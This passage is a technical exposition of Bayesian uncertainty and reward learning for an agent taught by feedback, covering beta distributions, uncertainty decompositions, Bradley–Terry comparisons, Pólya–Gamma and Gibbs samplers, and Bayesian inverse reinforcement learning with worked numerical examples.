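Suppose one agent's distribution for the approval rate of a step is Beta(2, 2) and another's is Beta(20, 20). Both have a mean of 0.5, so both agents assign approval a probability of 0.5. The table compares them with an agent that knows the rate is exactly 0.5.

| | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(20, 20) | Rate known to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next answer is an approval | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
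| The same probability after one more approval | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Probability of five approvals in a row | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Under Beta(2, 2), each approval raises the predicted probability of the next, so the probability of five in a row is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.714 × 0.75, or 0.107. If the rate is known to be 0.5, an approval doesn't change the prediction, so all five factors are 0.5.

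The size of each revision depends on the concentration, a + b. If we write an approval as 1 and a disapproval as 0, the beta update changes the mean as follows.

new mean = old mean + (answer − old mean) / (a + b + 1)

Concentration therefore measures how much new evidence it takes to change a belief. The agent with Beta(2, 2) needs 16 approvals in a row before it expects the next one with probability 0.9, while the agent with Beta(20, 20) needs 160. This interpretation is safe when the concentration comes from counted answers, but it needs testing when a neural network outputs the concentration directly.

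An agent with a Beta(20, 20) belief is slower to change its mind than one with Beta(2, 2) only when the new evidence is more answers of the same kind. If the teacher names the goal directly, both should change their minds equally quickly.

### What the common scores leave out

The top probability is the probability of the most likely possibility. For the next answer it is 0.5 under both distributions, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the agent gives one of the 25 goals on the grid a probability of 0.5. The other half could all be on one other goal, or it could be split evenly among the other 24, at about 2% each. With an error rate of 0.1, one answer favouring the single alternative would put it well ahead, but any one of the 24 less likely goals would need two such answers to become more likely than the top goal.

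Variance can refer to the next answer or to the approval rate. The variance of the next answer is m(1 − m), where m is the mean, so it is 0.25 for both agents, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20). The variance of the approval rate is 0.05 for the first and 0.006 for the second. But distributions with nearly the same variance can still change by different amounts after the same feedback. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(15, 15) both have a standard deviation of 0.090, yet a single disapproval lowers the mean of Beta(9, 1) from 0.9 to 0.818 and that of Beta(15, 15) only from 0.5 to 0.484.

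Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a list of possibilities. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy of the next answer is 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities, under both Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20), so it does not distinguish them. Entropy over candidate tasks has a different weakness, because it does not depend on what the tasks are.

Suppose the agent stands in the centre of the grid and considers three goals: A in the top right corner, B in the bottom right and C in the bottom left. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for A, B and C both have an entropy of 1 bit and a top probability of 0.5. In the first case, stepping right is correct for both A and B, so the agent can delay its question for two steps, until it reaches the right-hand edge. In the second case, no move suits both A and C, so any step has a 50% chance of being wrong. The agent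 has a reason to ask the teacher now only in the second case, and only if the penalty for asking is smaller than the penalty for the mistake it could prevent.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) draws on older work in decision theory to define uncertainty in a way that handles this case. The agent specifies a loss for every combination of action and outcome, finds the action with the lowest expected loss, and uses that expected loss as its uncertainty.

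uncertainty = minimum over actions of E[loss(action, outcome)]

If the penalty is 1 for an incorrect step and 0 for a correct one, the uncertainty is 0 between A and B and 0.5 between A and C. Variance and entropy are special cases of this measure. Variance is the right measure for an agent that must report a single number and is penalized by the squared error. Entropy is right for an agent that must report a whole distribution and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Two agents with the same beliefs may therefore need different scores if they face different decisions. Storing the distribution lets a designer compute whichever score is needed, whereas storing only one score requires knowing in advance which decision it is for.

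### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A common improvement on a single score is to report two. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain however much data came in. For the next answer Y and an unknown approval rate θ, the usual way to separate them is

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The total, H(Y), is the entropy of the next answer. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy the agent expects to remain once it knows the rate. The agent calculates it by taking the entropy of the answer at each possible rate and averaging over its distribution for θ. The mutual information, I(Y; θ), serves as the epistemic part. It is the average amount by which learning the rate would reduce the entropy. The table gives the split in bits for five beliefs that all have a mean of 0.5.

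| Belief about the approval rate | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 1 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the total entropy into two parts distinguishes Beta(2, 2) from Beta(20, 20), which have the same total. For beta distributions, the two parts together determine the concentration, and they determine the mean except for whether approval or disapproval is likelier. Beta(8, 4) and Beta(4, 8) therefore get identical scores.

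Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the last two rows. The formula makes most of the uncertainty aleatoric for an agent with a uniform distribution, but that agent supposedly knows nothing about the rate, so one would expect nearly all of its uncertainty to be epistemic. The formula also gives the highest epistemic score to an agent that already knows a great deal, namely that the teacher will always give the same answer. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

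Wimmer and colleagues also argue that shifting a belief without changing its width should not change its epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information, the measure of that uncertainty, does change, though only slightly in this example. It is 0.039 bits for a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85. The paper reports 0.08 for the second interval, about twice the value the formula gives.

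Their most practical criticism is that the aleatoric part depends on what the agent currently believes, so it can change as the agent learns. If an agent with a uniform prior sees ten approvals in a row, the aleatoric part falls from 0.72 to 0.36 bits, although this part is supposed to be irreducible. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing amounts of data, the aleatoric estimate also started high and fell in three of four cases, even though the noise in the images had not changed.

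Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that requirements like these are choices about how to score predictions, not conditions that every measure has to meet. Entropy and mutual information follow from a logarithmic loss, which treats a change from 0.98 to 0.99 as more important than a change from 0.50 to 0.51. It is therefore no surprise that a belief of the same width counts for more near the ends of the interval. Under squared loss, the corresponding split is

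m(1 − m) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

Here the epistemic part is the variance of the approval rate, which sideways moves do not affect. For Beta(2, 2), the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.20 from noise in the feedback and 0.05 from uncertainty about the rate. This answers the objection about sideways moves but not the one about ignorance, since the variance is also larger for the agent that has narrowed the rate down to either 0 or 1 than for the agent with a uniform distribution.

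Bickford Smith and colleagues make another criticism. They accept the formula but point out that the epistemic part is only the agent's estimate, based on its own beliefs, of how much uncertainty more data will remove. An agent with Beta(2, 2) expects its predictive entropy to fall by 0.158 bits in the long run. If the true rate is 0.95, the entropy will eventually fall by 0.71 bits, and if the true rate is 0.5, it will not fall at all. In experiments with conjugate models, they found that the estimate improved with more data but could be far off when the agent had little, which is when the agent most needs to know how much it could still learn.

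Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its definition. The example in the proof can be translated to the grid. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of the middle row, and the teacher never errs. The agent starts in the centre and only steps up and down. It has one bit of uncertainty about what the teacher would say to a step to the right, and all of it is mutual information, because knowing the goal would settle the answer. By the usual definition, more data should remove this uncertainty. But the teacher's answers to vertical steps are the same for both goals, so more of those steps would not help, although a single step to the right would reveal the goal. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. According to Alamri and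 colleagues, defenders of the distinction now make a similar claim, that what counts as epistemic depends on what the agent can change.

Young also shows that an observation can be highly informative about a hidden quantity but useless for the prediction that matters. Similarly, a question that separates goals A and B above removes a full bit of entropy but doesn't change the next step.

Despite these objections, *probly* (2026) still describes the entropy split as standard practice. Some researchers are looking for replacements. For example, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures for numerical outcomes that satisfy its own version of Wimmer and colleagues' requirements. This dispute matters less for an agent that already stores a beta distribution, because the agent can calculate any of these measures when needed. It can also answer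 questions that none of them covers, such as the probability of five approvals in a row.

### A single bet needs only the mean

There is a good argument that the agent does not need a second number at all. Suppose it can take a step once, earning u if the teacher approves and v if not, and nothing else depends on the result. Its expected payoff is

E[θ × u + (1 − θ) × v] = m × u + (1 − m) × v

The bet's expected utility depends only on the mean, m. Beta(2, 2), Beta(20, 20) and a known rate of 0.5 all have the same mean, so a coherent agent must value the three bets equally. Risk aversion doesn't alter this, because it changes only u and v. An agent that pays more for the bet with the known rate is paying for a difference that cannot affect what it receives.

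This argument is correct and applies beyond gambling. If an agent has to make one final choice between two actions, and the payoff depends only on whether the teacher approves, it should pick the action with the better mean, regardless of how certain each estimate is. The argument fails when the agent can learn from the result, when several outcomes depend on the same unknown rate, or when the payoff is not a linear function of the rate.

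A step that loses points on average can still be worth taking if its outcome improves later decisions. Suppose an approved step earns 1 point and a disapproved step loses 1.2, so a step loses 0.1 points on average when the mean approval probability is 0.5. The agent may take one trial step and then either stop or take ten more. With Beta(2, 2), an approval raises the mean to 0.6, and each further step then earns 0.12 points on average. The trial step is approved half the time, so the expected gain from the whole plan is −0.1 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.12, or 0.5 points. With Beta(20, 20), an approval raises the mean only to 0.512, and further steps still lose points on average, so the agent should not start.

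Uncertainty about the approval rate widens the spread of total approvals over many steps, even if the agent learns nothing along the way. All three agents expect 50 approvals in 100 steps, but the standard deviation of that total is 5 if the rate is known to be 0.5, about 9 under Beta(20, 20) and about 23 under Beta(2, 2). An agent that is wrong about the rate is wrong in the same direction at every step, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A designer who wants at least 40 approvals can't tell from the mean whether that is likely.

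### Payoffs that are not linear in the rate

Training language models on problems with checkable answers provides a real example of a non-linear payoff. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model answers each problem several times, a program marks the answers right or wrong, and the model learns from the differences within the group. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there are no differences to learn from. For a success rate θ and a group of G answers, the probability of a useful mixture is

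U(θ) = 1 − θ^G − (1 − θ)^G

In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) keep a beta distribution for the model's success rate on each problem and use it to choose problems for training. They score each problem by averaging U over the whole distribution instead of using the obvious score, U at the mean. This average has a simple formula because the probability that all G answers are right is the probability of G successes in a row.

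average of U = 1 − P(G successes in a row) − P(G failures in a row)

With groups of eight, any problem with a mean success rate of 0.5 scores 0.992 if the score uses only the mean. Averaged over the whole distribution, the score is 0.986 for Beta(20, 20) and 0.891 for Beta(2, 2). The average is lower because the model may solve such a problem half the time, or it may always solve it or always fail it, which would make the problem useless for training. This difference can reverse a ranking: a problem with a known success rate of 0.3 scores 0.942, which is below the Beta(2, 2) problem if the score uses only the mean, but above it if the score uses the whole distribution.

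Sha and colleagues prove that, for a given mean, the average rises with the concentration and stays below the score at the mean. This is because the curve of U against θ bends downwards, so spreading θ out lowers the average. Spread raises the average for a payoff whose curve bends upwards, such as a prize for five approvals in a row, which is won with probability θ^5. The table at the start of this section shows that this prize is worth most to the agent with Beta(2, 2). An agent that applied a fixed penalty or bonus for uncertainty would get one of these cases wrong.

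In the experiments, the initial beta distributions came from a smaller model's 16 answers to each problem. Sha and colleagues gave those 16 answers the weight of about four because they came from a different model. Over 16 training runs with each method, starting from these distributions instead of Beta(1, 1) reduced the share of useless groups in the first ten steps by 55%, while final accuracy was about the same. Both methods averaged U over the whole distribution, so the comparison shows the value of an informative prior, while the case for averaging rests on the proof.

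A score that favours problems with more certain estimates can also overlook useful ones. Of the 76 most useful problems, 21 started near the bottom of the ranking because the smaller model had solved them on every attempt or on none, and the method corrects a problem's estimate only after selecting it. In one run that Sha and colleagues examined, training had reached 69 of the 76 by step 30.

### Probabilities of probabilities

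Some philosophers and statisticians have been suspicious of distributions like Beta(2, 2), which assign probabilities to probabilities. If a probability is a degree of belief, such a distribution seems to express a belief about one's own belief, and it is unclear what would make that belief true.

Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, uses an example to argue that equal probabilities can reflect very different states of knowledge. Someone who has examined a penny and found it to be an honest coin gives heads a probability of one half, and might give the same probability to the claim that there was once life on Mars. A few tails in a row would hardly change the probability for the penny, but one new fact about Mars could completely change the other.

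To represent the difference, Jaynes introduces a set of propositions A_p, one for each p from 0 to 1. A_p states that the probability of A is p, whatever else one may have learned. If E is the agent's evidence and f(p) is the density it assigns to A_p, then

P(A | A_p, E) = p

P(A | E) = ∫ p × f(p) dp

The probability of A is the mean of the density, and the width shows how easily new evidence could change that probability. The density is therefore narrow for the penny and wide for Mars. The essay *the ap distribution* calls this "a way to give a probability about a probability". The density also saves memory, because an agent can update it with each new piece of evidence and then discard the evidence. For example, an agent can track an approval rate by storing two counts.

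Uncertainty about which distribution to use for the probability θ can be averaged into a single distribution, so the construction does not lead to an infinite regress of distributions over distributions. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) has one distribution for θ, the average of the two densities.

Repeated answers can also be modeled without beliefs about beliefs. *It's all in your head* (2026) presents de Finetti's representation theorem as the link between degrees of belief and chance. If an agent regards a sequence of answers that could continue indefinitely as exchangeable, then its probabilities for all possible runs of answers are the same as if it had a distribution over an unknown long-run frequency. On this view, Beta(2, 2) is a belief about how often the teacher will approve, or just a compact way to write the probabilities of all possible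 runs. In standard statistical notation, the event θ = p takes the place of A_p.

This interpretation does not work for the question of whether Mars ever had life, which has no long-run frequency. The density then has to represent how the agent would react to evidence in general, and one density can't do that well, because the same belief may be hard to shift with another photograph and easy to shift with a rock sample.

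### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning about unreliable sources, makes the amount of evidence visible. It describes an opinion about a yes-or-no matter with three numbers that add up to 1. After r approvals and s disapprovals, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

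A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the agent would use without any evidence. With a base rate of one half, the opinion corresponds exactly to Beta(r + 1, s + 1).

| Distribution | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| Beta(8, 4) | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.167 |

The uncertainty is 2 divided by the concentration. It is highest for the uniform distribution and falls with every answer, whatever the answer is, as Wimmer and colleagues would want of an ignorance score. When the agent has to bet, it multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. For Beta(8, 4) this gives 0.583 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.667, which is the mean of the beta distribution, as the argument about single bets requires.

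Subjective logic adds rules for combining opinions. Suppose the agent hears about the ten answers behind Beta(8, 4) from a messenger it trusts with probability 0.8. The usual rule multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.8 and moves the rest into uncertainty, which rises from 0.167 to 0.333. The corresponding beta distribution has only four answers behind it. Under this rule, uncertainty can never fall below 0.2, so even a report of a thousand answers from this messenger counts as no more than eight. That makes sense if the messenger may be inventing the whole report, but not if each answer has a separate 20% chance of being lost on the way. A variant of the method scales the counts directly, which would turn ten answers into eight.

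Some of the rules are approximations. For instance, an agent might multiply two beta-distributed rates to find the probability that two independent teachers will both approve. The product usually does not have a beta distribution, so subjective logic approximates it with a beta that has the right mean but may have the wrong variance.

### Two numbers are also a summary

A beta distribution is determined by only two numbers, a mean and a concentration, and it can mislead in the same way as a single score. Suppose the agent knows that the teacher's error rate is 0.2 and thinks the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The approval rate for a step to the right is then either 0.2 or 0.8. No single beta distribution can express this, just as none could express the earlier mixture of Beta(9, 1) and Beta(1, 9).

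The closest beta distribution, roughly Beta(0.89, 0.89), has the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.3). Both distributions give the first approval a probability of 0.5 and, after one approval, give the next a probability of 0.68. After ten approvals in a row, the correct probability of another is 0.8, whereas the beta distribution gives 0.92. The ten approvals have shown that the goal is on the right, but the teacher still errs one time in five, so the probability of approval can't rise above 0.8.

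## From yes-or-no feedback to comparisons and reward functions

If a teacher says "right" to two routes, the agent still doesn't know which one the teacher likes better. It can find out by showing both and asking. The usual likelihood for the answer is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B).

P(A over B) = σ(κ × (r(A) − r(B)))

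As before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The rationality coefficient κ, which many papers write as β, measures how strongly the teacher's choices follow differences in reward. A teacher with κ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large κ almost always picks the better option. With κ = 1, the teacher picks the worse of two routes 27% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3. The error rate therefore depends on how close the two options are in reward, whereas on the grid it was a constant, ε.

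### One beta distribution for each pair

The agent could ignore rewards and count the answers for each pair separately. If the teacher prefers A to B in seven comparisons out of ten, a uniform prior becomes Beta(8, 4), as it did for approvals. This update doesn't assume that the teacher's choices follow any reward function.

One drawback is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2 for K options, which is 300 for 25 routes and 499,500 for a thousand. The agent also learns nothing about one pair from answers about another. If the teacher prefers A to B nine times out of ten and B to C nine times out of ten, the agent's distribution for A against C is still Beta(1, 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add, so if both true rates are 0.9, the odds of choosing A over C are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1.

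Estimating each pair separately can also produce circular preferences. If the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in seven comparisons out of ten, all three distributions are Beta(8, 4) and no route is best. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a single reward function fits the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Here they sum to 3 × ln(7/3), or about 2.5.

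Ten answers per pair could produce such a cycle by chance, but Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies, and found cycles too large to be sampling noise. Separate beta distributions can record a real cycle, while a reward function has to average it out. Such averaging sometimes gives odd results. In an example based on Xing's, people choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, and B over C 88% of the time. A wins both its comparisons, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because of its large margin over C.

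### Why a shared reward function breaks the simple update

Despite this weakness, most reward learning methods use a shared reward function, because it lets the agent learn about many pairs from one answer. A simple version describes each route by a few features, such as its length and number of turns, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features. If the teacher chooses a longer route with fewer turns, the agent learns something about both weights, and so about routes it has never shown the teacher.

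A normal prior on the weights seems natural, since it worked for ratings. Suppose there is one weight w, and the two options differ by x in that feature. If the teacher picks the first option, the posterior is

p(w | choice) ∝ exp(−w²/2) × σ(κwx)

for a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of a normal density is a quadratic function of w. The logistic likelihood adds −ln(1 + e^(−κwx)), which is not quadratic, so the posterior is not normal. Each new comparison multiplies in another logistic curve, and the agent has to remember every distinct comparison instead of a few totals.

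With κ = 1 and x = 1, the posterior after one choice has a mean of 0.413 and a standard deviation of 0.911. It is slightly lopsided, with its peak at 0.401. A computer can find these numbers by evaluating the formula at, say, 100 values of w. With ten weights, the same method would need 100^10 evaluations.

### Gamma priors and hidden waiting times

Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, recovered simple updates by adding variables that nobody observes. They wrote the model in terms of a positive strength λ for each option. If λ = exp(κr), the Bradley–Terry model becomes

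P(A over B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

This is also the probability that A finishes first in an imaginary race where each option's finishing time has an exponential distribution with rate λ. If the agent knew how long the races had lasted, it could learn each strength with the gamma update described earlier for emergency stops, counting wins as events and race times as hours.

The agent doesn't know the times, so it samples them from the appropriate distribution. Let n_ij be the number of comparisons between options i and j, and W_i the number that option i won. Each strength has a Gamma(a, b) prior, where a acts like a count of wins and b like an amount of time. The agent then repeats two steps.

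Z_ij | strengths ~ Gamma(n_ij, λ_i + λ_j)

λ_i | times ~ Gamma(a + W_i, b + sum of Z_ij over all opponents j)

Each round first draws a total race time for each pair, given the current strengths, and then draws new strengths, given those times. This procedure is a Gibbs sampler, and after enough rounds the strengths it draws are a sample from the exact posterior.

With only two options, the sampler gives the same result as counting wins. If A wins seven comparisons out of ten and a = 1, the second step draws λ_A from a gamma distribution with count 8 and λ_B from one with count 4, both with the same time. The ratio λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) then exactly follows a Beta(8, 4) distribution. With three or more options, the times differ and the agent needs the repeated draws.

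Caron and Doucet applied an extension for rankings to a season of NASCAR races with 87 drivers. Maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the results most probable, has no solution for these data because four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so their estimated strengths fall towards zero. An earlier analysis had to remove these drivers, but Caron and Doucet could keep them by using a gamma prior. The prior also made estimates from small samples less extreme. P. Jones entered one race and came fourth, while M. Martin entered 36 and finished twelfth on average. On a logarithmic scale, the maximum likelihood estimates were 2.74 for Jones and 0.67 for Martin. The Bayesian estimates were 0.11 for Jones (standard deviation 0.48) and 0.79 for Martin (standard deviation 0.17).

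Both conditional updates are exact, but the agent gets samples from the posterior instead of a formula for it. Successive samples are similar, so it needs many of them (50,000 rounds for the NASCAR data). Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so only the prior determines the overall scale. The biggest limitation for reward learning is that each option has its own independent strength. The agent needs only 25 strengths for 25 routes instead of 300 beta distributions, but comparisons among those routes give it no information about a new route.

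### Pólya–Gamma variables for reward weights

*Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables* (Polson, Scott and Windle, 2012) uses an identity for the logistic function to derive a similar method for models with features and a normal prior.

σ(ψ) = ½ × e^(ψ/2) × average of e^(−ωψ²/2)

The average is over a positive random variable ω with a Pólya–Gamma distribution, which Polson and colleagues define as an infinite weighted sum of gamma variables. For any fixed ω, the exponent is quadratic in ψ, so if the agent knew ω, the likelihood would have the shape of a normal density and the ordinary normal update would apply.

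The agent again alternates between two steps. Given the current weight w, it draws a value of ω for each comparison from a Pólya–Gamma distribution that depends on κwx. Given these values, it draws a new w from a normal distribution with

precision = prior precision + κ² × Σ ωx²

mean = (prior precision × prior mean + κ × Σ (y − ½)x) / precision

Here y is 1 if the teacher chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second. With several weights the formulas have the same form, but the precision becomes a matrix.

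In effect, the method turns each comparison into a numerical rating with precision ω. If w is currently 0, the average ω is ¼. For the single comparison above, with κ = 1 and x = 1, fixing ω at ¼ gives a posterior precision of 1.25 and a mean of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, close to the exact 0.413. As the predicted choice becomes more certain, ω tends to be smaller, so a comparison with an obvious answer counts for less.

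Polson and colleagues emphasise that the sampler draws from the correct posterior and needs no tuning. Their method for generating Pólya–Gamma variables accepts at least 99.9% of its proposals. However, the agent needs a hidden variable for every distinct comparison, and with many weights it must invert a large matrix in each round. A carefully chosen standard sampler was slightly faster in simple models with plenty of data, but the Pólya–Gamma method was the most efficient in nearly all other cases.

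The normal prior can also link options that have no measured features. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) applies Pólya–Gamma sampling to comparisons between local areas, with a prior that correlates the areas' levels. Comparisons involving one area then inform the estimates for related areas. An agent could use the same kind of prior for similar routes.

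### Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution

An agent that has to respond immediately may not have time for thousands of draws. It can instead find the peak of the posterior and use a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature there. For the single comparison above, this gives a mean of 0.401 and a standard deviation of 0.898, compared with the exact values of 0.413 and 0.911. The agent stores only a mean and a variance, as it would with a conjugate prior.

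The normal approximation can fail badly when the evidence is one-sided. Suppose the prior on w has a standard deviation of 10, and the first option wins all five comparisons. The exact posterior is very lopsided, with a peak at 4.7 and a mean of about 9.3, and it gives a 0.1% probability that w is negative. The normal approximation is symmetric around 4.7 and puts that probability at 13%, which would make the agent far too doubtful about which option is better.

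Other methods choose the approximating distribution differently. Caron and Doucet mention expectation propagation, which is fast and may suit very large problems, but its convergence was poorly understood when they wrote. A neural network that outputs the parameters of a beta distribution for any pair also avoids the integral, though its output isn't guaranteed to be a posterior. All these methods fix the form of the approximating distribution in advance, so more computing time doesn't remove the error.

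### Sampling reward functions from demonstrations

Demonstrations raise a further difficulty because a step's immediate reward doesn't show whether the step was a good idea. On the grid, most steps towards the goal earn nothing until the agent arrives. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore bases the likelihood on Q, the total future reward (with later rewards discounted) if the person takes an action and then behaves optimally.

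P(action | state, r) = exp(κQ(state, action)) / sum of exp(κQ) over all available actions

The agent has to solve a planning problem to calculate Q for one candidate reward function. If each of the 25 cells can have any number as its reward, the candidates form a 25-dimensional space.

Ramachandran and Amir explored the space of reward functions with a sampler called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change. If the change increases the posterior density, the sampler accepts it. Otherwise, the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels from this ratio, so the agent never has to compute it. PolicyWalk also keeps track of the best policy for the current reward function. It replans only when a proposed change makes a different policy optimal, and it usually starts from a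 nearly correct plan.

Any prior over rewards is possible. For problems with a few goals and many unimportant states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a beta distribution with peaks at both ends. Here the beta distribution describes a state's reward rather than an approval rate, and the posterior is no longer a beta distribution.

They proved that, with a uniform prior, the sampler gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They consider this harmless because the agent can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But shrinking the rewards without raising κ makes the assumed demonstrator noisier, so the proof does not cover a fairly reliable demonstrator in a large environment.

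Once the agent has a sample of reward functions, it can plan for their average. Ramachandran and Amir showed that this minimises the expected loss from acting on the wrong policy. As with a single bet, this holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. In their simulations, which had between 10 and 1,000 states, this produced better policies than an earlier method that fitted one reward function to the behaviour.

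Planning is still the most computationally demanding part of PolicyWalk. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reversed the calculation with ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes Q-values and computes the rewards that would produce them, which takes little more than a subtraction.

reward = Q now − γ × expected best Q in the next state

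The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each ValueWalk step takes little computation and its gradient is easy to compute, so the sampler can make larger moves that it is still likely to accept. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems, where it still samples from the true posterior. With continuous states, it has to approximate both the Q-function and the average over next states.

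When a person guides a robot arm, the likelihood also has an intractable denominator, because it covers every motion the person could have chosen. Comparisons avoid this problem because the denominator for a choice between two options has only two terms. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that ignoring the denominator can make a robot learn the wrong reward. In one of their examples, a robot that ignores it and treats the person as nearly perfect always learns to hold a cup upright, even when the person demonstrates the opposite.

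The solution is to generate an artificial demonstration for each proposed reward function, so that the unknown denominators cancel when the sampler compares the new reward function with the old one. In a study where ten people corrected a robot arm by hand in three tasks, this method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than ignoring the denominator, estimating it from random motions or replacing it with its largest term. In a simple test, it took 20% longer than the last two alternatives for the same number of iterations. A separate sampler generates the artificial demonstrations, so the method becomes exact only as the number of draws grows.

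### What mistakes reveal

A teacher who never makes a mistake reveals which of two options is better but not by how much. They choose a slightly better route every time, and a far better route every time too. A teacher who sometimes errs chooses the slightly better route less consistently. If the true probability of choosing A over B is p, the Bradley–Terry model gives the difference in reward as

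r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / κ

With κ = 1, for instance, a teacher who chooses A 73% of the time reveals a difference of 1.

The size of the difference matters when the agent has to take risks. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10. But an error-free teacher who compares the outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000, so the agent can't learn which action to take from these comparisons, however many it gets.

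A noisy teacher's answers can show how much better one outcome is than another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the teacher sees everything that happens, enough comparisons determine the best policy, though not always the reward function. But learning the size of the difference from a practical number of answers requires the teacher to make mistakes fairly often. Suppose the win is worth either 8 or 12 more than the safe outcome. A teacher with κ = 0.1 prefers the win 69% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second, so a few hundred answers can tell them apart. With κ = 1, the teacher makes a mistake about once in 3,000 answers in the first case and once in 163,000 in the second, so telling them apart would take thousands of answers.

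We can calculate which κ is most useful for measuring a given difference. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly 1/(nκ²p(1 − p)). The table shows how many comparisons the agent needs to estimate a true difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| κ | Chance of a mistake | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 230 |
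| 5 | 0.7% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The best teacher for this purpose is wrong about one time in twelve, because answers are too random at a lower κ and too predictable at a higher one.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied an agent that can choose which teacher to ask. They first proved that the posterior over reward weights converges to the true weights as the number of random comparisons grows, if every teacher's κ is positive and finite. On average, each answer favours the true weights over any other set that predicts different choice probabilities. Over many answers this evidence accumulates without limit, so the probability of the wrong weights falls to zero. The proof needs the condition on κ because every set of weights predicts a coin flip when κ = 0, and all weights that rank the options in the same order make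 the same predictions when κ is infinite.

The theorem assumes that the prior doesn't rule out the true weights, that the comparisons are varied enough to distinguish those weights from every alternative, and that the agent knows each teacher's κ. The last assumption matters because comparisons, like demonstrations, can't separate κ from the overall scale of the rewards. With a single teacher, this ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy, but with several teachers, a wrong κ for one of them can distort the estimated weights.

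Barnett and colleagues also found that a less rational teacher can sometimes be more informative. A high κ is best when the agent has no idea which of two options is better, because the teacher's answer reliably shows which one is. But if the agent already knows the order and has a fairly narrow estimate of the difference, it can learn more from a teacher with a κ of about 1.

In a simulated restaurant recommendation task, an agent had to learn the weights of three features: cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant catered for vegans. It could ask 100 questions of 21 teachers, whose rationality κ ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the teacher who would most reduce the expected error worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, a random one or one with κ = 1. The agent started with highly rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as it became more certain. The score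 measured the accuracy of the learned weights. If an agent only needs to know which of two restaurants is better, the most rational teacher is the best one to ask.

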